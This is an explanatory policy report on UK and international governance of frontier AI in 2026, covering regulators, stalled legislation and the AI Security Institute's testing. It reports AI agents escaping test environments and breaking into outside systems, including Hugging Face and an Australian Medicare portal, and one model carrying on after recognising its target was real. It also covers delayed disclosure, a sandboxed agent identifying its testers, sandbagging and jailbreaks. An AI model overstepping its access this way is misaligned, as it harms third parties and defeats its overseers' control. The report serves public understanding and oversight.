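# Governing frontier AI in the United Kingdom and internationally: the competing approaches

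## What is frontier AI, and what tools do governments have to govern it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse data and do many other things, unlike software built for a single job such as reading X-rays. Because the definition is relative, the models it covers keep changing, and a model that led the field in 2024 is unremarkable in late 2026. Lawmakers who need a fixed threshold have to pick a stand-in for capability, usually the amount of computation used to train the model. The newest models also work as agents, completing tasks through a long series of actions on a computer, such as running programs, opening websites and sending requests, with little human direction.

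Few companies train frontier models, because training one takes vast numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of money. In late 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta some way behind. All four are American. China's main developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Britain has a partial claim to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet.

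### Where a government can step in

Governments can first intervene during training, when the developer runs enormous quantities of data through its chips to produce the model. A government can ask for notice of large training runs, require protection against theft of the model, or cap the size of a run. Large data centres are hard to hide, which makes enforcement easier. But nobody can predict with much confidence what a model will be able to do before it exists, so a rule at this stage applies to harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

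The next stage is internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, before or without public release. Developers use their own models to write code, do research and attempt difficult tests. Rules on monitoring, record-keeping and secure test environments apply at this stage, and they can cover models the developer never intends to sell. But outsiders can't observe this stage unless the company or a law gives them access.

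A model's release gets most of the attention. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the public can use it, looking for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking or biology and checking whether the safeguards hold. The test covers the system only as it was set up at the time, and the same system may behave quite differently with other tools or more time. Scimex's *Expert Reaction* collects comments on an incident in which an AI agent obtained credentials and moved through several computer systems. One specialist quoted there argued that the danger in an agent develops over a sequence of actions, which a single benchmark score cannot capture.

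Once a model is in use, a government can regulate the hospital, bank or individual using it. This suits harms that depend on the setting, such as an unfair hiring decision, but these users cannot fix a flaw in the model itself. As long as the developer runs the model on its own machines, it can also watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model quickly.

The remaining tools apply after an incident. They include duties to report it, powers to investigate it, compensation, and perhaps orders to switch a system off. They can deal with problems that earlier checks missed, but only after the damage has happened and only if somebody notices the incident.

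Open-weight release disrupts this sequence. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, copies spread to machines that nobody has a record of. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or see who is using it, and users can remove its safeguards. No government can reverse the release, so any rule meant to stop the spread has to apply beforehand.

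Defenders sometimes need the same property. When the AI platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, it first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack code. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company instead did the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. A rule against open weights would have taken that option away.

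### The tools

The lightest tool is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that a company makes but is not legally required to keep. Technical standards are agreed written specifications for building, testing or managing something. They are not binding by themselves, but contracts and statutes can refer to them. A testing institute is a government body with the expertise to evaluate models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, examines models but cannot order a developer to do anything.

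Parliament can compel companies through a statute, which sets legal duties and gives a regulator the power to demand information, forbid conduct and impose penalties. Liability relies more on the courts, which make a company pay for harm it has caused and so give it a reason to take care beforehand. A ban forbids an activity outright; the one now under discussion would cover artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human ability. Treaties create obligations between states and need verification, a way to check that each party has done what it says without relying on trust.

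These tools work at different stages. A ban on ASI has to take effect during training or earlier, because by release it is too late. Under liability law, victims can get compensation only after they are harmed, and only if they can find out who caused the harm. Testing institutes have focused on the period just before release, largely because that is when developers have been willing to give them access.

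A more basic difficulty for the UK is that most developers are based outside its territory. British law can reach what a company sells in the UK, its data centres on British soil, and its offices and staff there. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says it regularly engages with OpenAI and Anthropic as a supervisor, according to ITPro's *Reports*. But British law cannot easily reach a training run or an internal test in the United States or China.

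Banning a foreign model from the British market would deprive British users of it but leave it running everywhere else. The Cabinet Office made much the same point when it rejected a proposed emergency "kill switch". A legal briefing published by Mondaq (2026) quotes it as saying that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off". Relying on developers' goodwill also has a weakness, because they can decline to cooperate. Anthropic was not legally required to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, and another Mondaq briefing reports that it decided not to.

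### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other people's computers. Until then, a sceptic could regard loss of control as something seen only in laboratory demonstrations. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' instructions and they cannot readily stop or correct it.

The best documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. In July OpenAI was internally testing its models' ability to hack, with their usual safeguards reduced to measure the most they could do. The models, running as agents, got out of the test environment and, over several days ending on 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. According to a Mondaq briefing on the later House of Lords debate, around 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages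 and files, and 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with its public models. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, later listed five customer datasets and one database among the data accessed. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, but that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

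OpenAI first disclosed the incident on 21 July, saying that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true, but it made OpenAI look better than the fuller chronology it published on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the decisive alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and the link to Hugging Face to 20 July. There had been warning signs since 12 May, when agents began leaving one another unauthorised messages during training. An internal team saw some of this later that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not recognise its significance.

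The model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a regime based only on pre-deployment testing would not have covered it. AISI had evaluated another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to OpenAI had found such models increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations. AISI had measured the ability correctly but had no control over how OpenAI then ran its own tests. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards on purpose, which makes the episode weaker evidence of how its public products behave, though the company still called it a "warning shot".

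Anthropic responded by checking its own records, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three cases among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, which it did not name. From one they took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another case a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers, one of them at a security company whose credentials it then captured. Anthropic notified all three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the access.

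Anthropic classed these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The models' instructions said that the exercise was a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake by Anthropic and its testing contractor had left one open. That is a fair distinction from OpenAI's case, but it does not account for the behaviour of the oldest of the three models, which recognised that its target was real and carried on. The newest stopped once it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

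In the third case, early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the Australian government's health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who announced the breach on 24 September, called it "obviously unacceptable" and objected most to the delay.

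Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show the stages of that delay. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It wrote to the agency concerned only on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. The government was also slow. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute.

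| Who was affected | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When the developer told those affected | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 2026, ending on the 13th | 19–20 July | By 21 July; Hugging Face had already caught it | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Three unnamed organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July; one not yet reached by the 30th | 30 July |
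| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

Google and Meta then disclosed that their agents had also accessed outside systems (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Anthropic reported a fourth breach in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). In October OpenAI reported four more cases, two of which it rated "critical" and had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

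Much of the argument since has been about what companies must disclose. OpenAI knew in the spring that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, but did not disclose this until Reuters reported it in September. The company said the episode was not a security incident, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Until then it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's makers did not intend, "largely as a research question", according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It has since adopted a framework for regular reporting, which it wrote itself. The United States has gone further. After Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had misused some government websites, the White House said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties, according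 to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against breaking into computers, before making new ones. Those laws may be hard to apply because such offences commonly depend on what a person knew and intended, and no person directed these break-ins. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether the complaint to law enforcement would stand. In Britain, the incidents strengthened calls for legislation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August that the government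 would consider regulation to require testing before deployment if that seemed the right mechanism, and in September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban ASI.

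## How does the UK regulate frontier AI now, and why has it passed no dedicated law?

The UK has no Act of Parliament on frontier AI. Instead, about 90 regulators apply the laws they already enforce to what people do with AI, each within its own field. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) deals with personal data, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) with competition and consumer protection, and Ofcom with broadcasting and online safety. Developers also voluntarily let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test many of their models before release.

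Ministers say that regulating AI by its use leaves room for innovation, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But developers make most of the decisions that determine how safe a model is before anybody uses it.

### What a regulator can and cannot reach

If a British bank uses a frontier model to look for security flaws in its own software, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, can ask who approved this, who checks the results and how fast staff fix the flaws. The FCA has already started asking firms about such uses. The law firm TLT (2026) summarised the FCA's recent review of how firms are using, and preparing for, frontier models with hacking abilities. The FCA warned that these models find flaws faster than many firms can respond to them. It also found that the value a firm gets depends on its controls and human oversight,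 whichever model it uses.

All of this concerns the bank. If the model has a weak safeguard, the FCA can press the bank to stop using the model, but it cannot make the developer fix the safeguard and had no say in the model's release. If the developer's agents escaped from an internal test in California and broke into the bank's systems, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the FCA could question the bank about its defences. The ICO could investigate any loss of personal data, but no British regulator could have inspected the test beforehand.

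Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, described the same gap in September 2026. According to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*, the committee said that the laws which could apply to AI focus on users rather than designers, and that regulators have no power to test systems before release. Its chair, Alex Sobel, also sponsors the bill to ban ASI, so he is not a neutral judge of whether Britain needs new law. But there is little dispute about the gap, since ministers themselves rely on voluntary agreements for testing before release.

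Copyright law applies more directly to how a model is made, because training usually involves copying text or pictures that belong to somebody, but it matters a great deal where the copying happens. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, alleging among other things that the company had copied its images to train an image generator. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) recounts that by the time of the trial Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned that claim. Most frontier developers train their models abroad, so most people who wanted to sue them in Britain over training would face the same obstacle.

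### The bill that never appeared

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out the present arrangement in a March 2023 white paper, a formal statement of government policy. It left AI to existing regulators and gave them general principles to apply, but no new powers. Gina Neff, professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, wrote in New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025) that the approach was always a stopgap while the government waited to see what else it needed.

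Labour, then in opposition, wanted firmer rules. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that summer, proposed a statutory code. According to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, companies would have had to tell the government if they planned to develop AI above a certain level of capability, run safety tests with independent oversight, and share the test data. The duty to notify would have applied before training began. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election then promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (page 38, according to Computing's *IT Essentials*).

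After Labour won, the promise became a single line in the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the parliamentary session. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. The government had pulled an AI bill from the speech at the last minute without disclosing why, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. Bird & Bird's lawyers also checked the background notes and found nothing about what the requirements would be.

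Ministers next planned a short bill for the autumn of 2024. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, it would have made developers give their models to AISI for testing, turning an existing practice into a duty. Such a duty matters mainly when a developer refuses, as Anthropic later did with Claude Mythos 5.1. A draft was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024, but none appeared. Early in 2025 the government delayed the bill until the summer because it wanted to align with the new US administration and feared a backlash from it.

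In July 2025 Feryal Clark, a minister in the technology department, repeated the government's promise to legislate to meet its manifesto commitment, in answer to a parliamentary question about compulsory pre-deployment testing (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). But a year after the election ministers had introduced no bill and, as City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* pointed out, had not even published a consultation.

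By October 2025 the plan had grown into a comprehensive bill that would also cover AI's use of copyrighted material, according to Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025). The addition probably made the bill harder to pass. AI and copyright had dominated the final exchanges between the Commons and the Lords over another measure, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A combined bill would have reopened that dispute and delayed rules for a handful of frontier developers until it was settled.

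In early December 2025 Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill. Ministers instead hoped to deal with AI harms through the Online Safety Act, and they were amending the crime and policing bill to deal with child sexual abuse material, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), which credits Politico with the story. That month more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign group Control AI's call for binding rules. Kendall's department insisted that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep pace with the technology, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

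The government had also signalled a consultation in the autumn of 2025, but Computer Weekly's contributor, who sponsors a private member's bill on AI regulation, was still waiting for it in the spring of 2026. In June, during Keir Starmer's last weeks as Prime Minister, a member of the House of Lords asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. The member said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister replied that AISI had tested the models before launch and that the government had advised companies about the risks, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that on 8 July Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, told Parliament that legislation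 could eventually form part of the government's approach.

### Who runs AI policy under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister later that month with other priorities, mainly the cost of living, social care and moving power to the regions. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI then seemed "largely peripheral" to him. But he reorganised AI policy in his first week, abolishing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created three years earlier, and sharing out its work. The government said it wanted every department to work on technology policy, rather than just one. Narayan gained the right to attend Cabinet, but not as a full Cabinet minister.

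On 24 July the government launched an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, in what Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) presented as a move to put AI at the centre of government. With the Cabinet committee that Burnham added in November, the arrangement looks like this:

| Body | Its part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| AI Cabinet committee (chair: the Prime Minister) | Pursuing the opportunities of AI while managing it safely |
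| AI Taskforce (chair: Lord Vallance) | Leading the wider programme of work; reports directly to the Prime Minister |
| Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | In charge of AISI and of the Taskforce, which supports the Prime Minister |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | AI adoption and preparedness; frontier and emerging technologies |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Oversight of Ofcom; the Government Digital Service; the government's AI incubator |

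In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) found it unclear how much of this Narayan would oversee from day to day. AISI, which knows the most about frontier models, is at the centre of government, while the department responsible for frontier technology also has to attract investment. A consultant who works closely with government told Ball that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October. Developers disclosed most of their agents' break-ins during those months.

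Narayan spoke more firmly as the disclosures mounted but avoided committing to a bill. In August he said he would consider compulsory testing, adding that the priority was public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism", ITPro reported. In September the government declined to support Sobel's proposed ban but remained open to narrower measures on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

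Narayan (2026) gave a fuller answer on 12 October in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to the Commons. He accepted that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. He extended a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in the government's own software. Its pilot had found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses across 18 departments. Officials would also plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and explore how British expertise in hardware could help verify developers' claims. He was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (the CSR Bill), which sets security rules for essential services and was then before the Lords. Nearly all of these measures added to what the state itself could do. None of them placed an obligation on developers, and Narayan gave no date for a law that would.

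In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but put more emphasis on expert institutions. His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children working in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so Britain appointed four inspectors. This is a good argument for having a body like AISI but a weaker one for leaving AISI as it is, because the inspectors had legal powers under an Act of Parliament and could enter a mill without the owner's consent.

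On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet and was extremely relieved that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. Over the previous weekend AISI had warned him in writing that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and the Department for Work and Pensions was dealing with a cyber attack that he believed AI tools had enabled.

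Burnham announced the new Cabinet committee that day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also mentions another £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December. Burnham asked developers to be transparent, without requiring it, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also sought an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, through the G20. The only bill he promised to pass was the CSR Bill.

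### The reasons for waiting

Ministers have changed their reasons for not legislating more than once since 2024, and the result has been the same each time.

The most constant reason has been growth. Successive governments have wanted Britain to attract AI companies and to use their products widely, and have worried that binding rules would discourage both. In November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that safeguards would help growth, because people and firms will not take up AI that they do not trust. It calculated from OECD productivity estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. That figure does not show how much of the gain depends on safety law. The committee's claim about trust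 is plausible but needs its own evidence, as does ministers' fear that rules would drive companies away.

Ministers also argue that existing regulators can adapt faster than Parliament can rewrite an Act. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules, since a capability threshold set in statute in 2024 would already look dated, but a weaker one to a general power to inspect a model or demand information about it, which need not mention any particular technology. But officials from three existing regulators, the ICO, Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that technology was moving faster than traditional regulation, Computer Weekly reported. The Commission's budget has been frozen for more than ten years.

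At Labour's 2026 party conference Narayan went further, arguing that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law, according to Breese. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed. If they copy other material, they risk a civil lawsuit from its owners but are unlikely to be committing a crime. Both of Narayan's points are about building a model in Britain, and neither would stop a British company from using one built abroad.

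Ministers now argue most often that one country cannot regulate frontier AI alone. Narayan made this argument in October, pointing out that capable, openly released models will reach Britain whatever Parliament decides. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December. He told the BBC that no one country could pass a law for frontier development, because it happens in the United States and, some way behind, in China. He added that Britain might lose access to models if the law required developers to submit them for testing. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. He is right that a British Act could not stop a training run in California. But the leading developers were just as American in 2024, when Labour promised binding rules for them, and the bill it then prepared was about testing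 their models, wherever they had trained them.

Critics reply that waiting does not keep the law simple. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, warned that wait-and-see inevitably becomes "whack-a-mole". Events since then have largely supported her warning. Besides the measures of December 2025, the government has banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, announced a social media ban for under-16s that will need separate legislation, and begun adding to the CSR Bill. Computer Weekly reports that the government says it also needs new primary legislation for frontier AI, copyright, chatbots, and a testing scheme called the AI Growth Lab.

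Piecemeal law can be sensible. Parliament can ban fake intimate images quickly, and everybody understands the offence, whereas a general AI Act might take years and define the problem badly. But the UK's piecemeal laws mostly miss the risks of frontier AI. They deal with particular products and victims, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during the companies' own tests. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on training, internal deployment and containment among ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, along with the lack of any statutory power to gain access to a model.

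The critics disagree about what should fill these gaps, which has made it easier for ministers to delay filling them. Labour's original promise covered a handful of companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single regulator and rules for the entire AI supply chain, with bans on some uses. The business committee proposes a bill on safety and security, while Computer Weekly's contributor wants one covering every sector of the economy. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 89% of the people it polled support an independent regulator, but that does not settle whether the regulator should oversee a few American laboratories or every British employer that uses a chatbot.

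## What do AI safety and security institutes do, and what can they not do without legal powers?

Britain has no frontier AI regulator, so ministers depend on AISI to find out what the newest models can do. Its scientists and engineers test models, report weaknesses to the developers and advise ministers on the risks.

### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak's government founded the body as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That mission requires access to models but not the power to change them, and ministers did not give the institute that power.

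By May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute had a team of more than 30 in London and was about to open an office in San Francisco, close to the American developers. It also published its first results, for five publicly available models. According to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Government's trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors in San Francisco*, all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safety rules, and none could complete longer and more complex tasks without human oversight.

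In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It would stop focusing on bias and free speech and concentrate on cyber security and crime, according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, though Kyle said that its work "won't change". In *Letter AI Security Institute*, he told Parliament that some risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so loss of control stayed within AISI's remit.

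The AI Security Institute (AISI) now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, and describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It has recruited well even though it pays less than private companies. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

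On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is about twice the annual figure, although governments usually spread such sums over several years. The Budget also included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. AISI and the new unit will therefore share the work on agents.

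### How a test runs

AISI tests models with the developer's consent, under voluntary agreements. Some of these partnerships go beyond testing. In December 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to work with AISI on foundational safety research, according to the UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*. By then AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to a copy of its review of the year on Longterm Wiki.

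Once they have access, AISI's staff choose tests for the risks that concern them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) lists the main areas as hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of safeguards, and influence over people. Many of the tests run on Inspect, free software that AISI wrote. The tester supplies the tasks, the tools the model may use and a method of scoring, and Inspect runs the model on the tasks and records what it did.

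In a typical hacking test, called "capture the flag", the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Harder simulations link many steps together, as a real attack would. Other staff, known as red-teamers, pose as malicious users and try to persuade or trick the model into breaking its safety rules. Some questions need human volunteers. AISI's study of how well AI can persuade people, published in *Science*, had more than 76,000 participants.

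AISI then takes its findings to the developer, which can fix the problems before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. AISI publishes some results for individual models and combines others in reports on trends. It has no power to make a developer act on its findings.

Tests also have a technical weakness, because a model may behave differently if it works out that it is being tested. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software safely, on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that can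 work out where it is may also work out that it is being tested. AISI has built tests for one version of this problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its real ability.

### What the tests have found

The best-known measurement by the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, defined as the time a human expert would need. Longer tasks generally involve more steps and more chances to go wrong. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 with its first overall findings from two years of testing, estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.

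By April 2026 AISI had cut that estimate to four months, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. If a model can complete a one-hour task today, its successor a year from now would complete a task of nearly three hours at the old rate, or eight hours at the new one. Such trends depend on the tasks the testers choose, and a few strong models can shift them considerably, so the exact figure is less reliable than the direction.

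One of those strong models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found it substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before, with the largest gains in the multi-step simulations. The model also did better when AISI gave it more computing power, which suggested that AISI had not yet seen its limit. But Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* noted that AISI had tested the model in controlled conditions and had given it explicit instructions and access to the target systems. The tests therefore measured what the model could do with that help, whereas a real attacker would first have to gain access to the systems.

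Ministers acted quickly. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models were becoming capable of work that had previously required rare expertise. This is roughly how the system should work, with AISI finding a threat and the government warning the people at risk. But all the advice was for potential victims, and none of it bound the company that had built the model.

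Model safeguards improved between one generation and the next. AISI's red-teamers had needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round a model's safety rules across many kinds of request. With the newer models they needed several hours, about 40 times as long, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That much expert work would deter a casual user but would be unlikely to deter a hostile state, and AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

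### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a letter about the pace of AI development. AISI published it the next day at his request. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Developers already use their models to help build the next ones. The directors wrote that full self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

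Their main warning was that AI could outpace human oversight, though they said they remained "highly uncertain". They also told Burnham that existing safety techniques had significant limitations, and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Signs of self-improvement might be available only after it had started, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

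The letter was a judgement by well-informed officials, and AISI cannot test it as it can test a model's hacking ability. It is still credible, because AISI sees models before most outsiders do and, unlike a developer, has no product to sell. But self-improvement would happen during internal deployment, and AISI's agreements mostly give it models that are nearly ready for release. A test just before launch is therefore a poor way to catch the first signs of self-improvement if they appear late and inside a laboratory in California.

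Burnham's response gave AISI more to do but no new powers. The Prime Minister's Office said AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries.

### Access by consent

AISI's access has been in doubt almost from the start. In May 2024, six months after leading developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns about press reports that some had not. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish its reasons. Ministers did not confirm which companies, if any, had withheld access. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether developers were keeping their promises, which was a weakness of the arrangement.

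The 2026 dispute was more serious because it involved another government. In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. The government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. De Zoete acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had told AISI that no other organisation outside the United States had it.

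On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before its partners received the models, and that it applied this policy to every new frontier model. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had by then declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

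As reported, this was a request to delay access rather than a permanent ban. AISI could still test a model before its public release if the American review finished early enough, but the US government would set the timetable. The companies had reason to take the request seriously because the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 may therefore have been less voluntary than it first appeared.

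Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. This probably understates the interruption, because it matches the gap between Politico's report and one in the Telegraph on 11 October, and Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model weeks before Politico's story. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He said officials had been working with the companies and the US government to "retain" access, including at a gathering of developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

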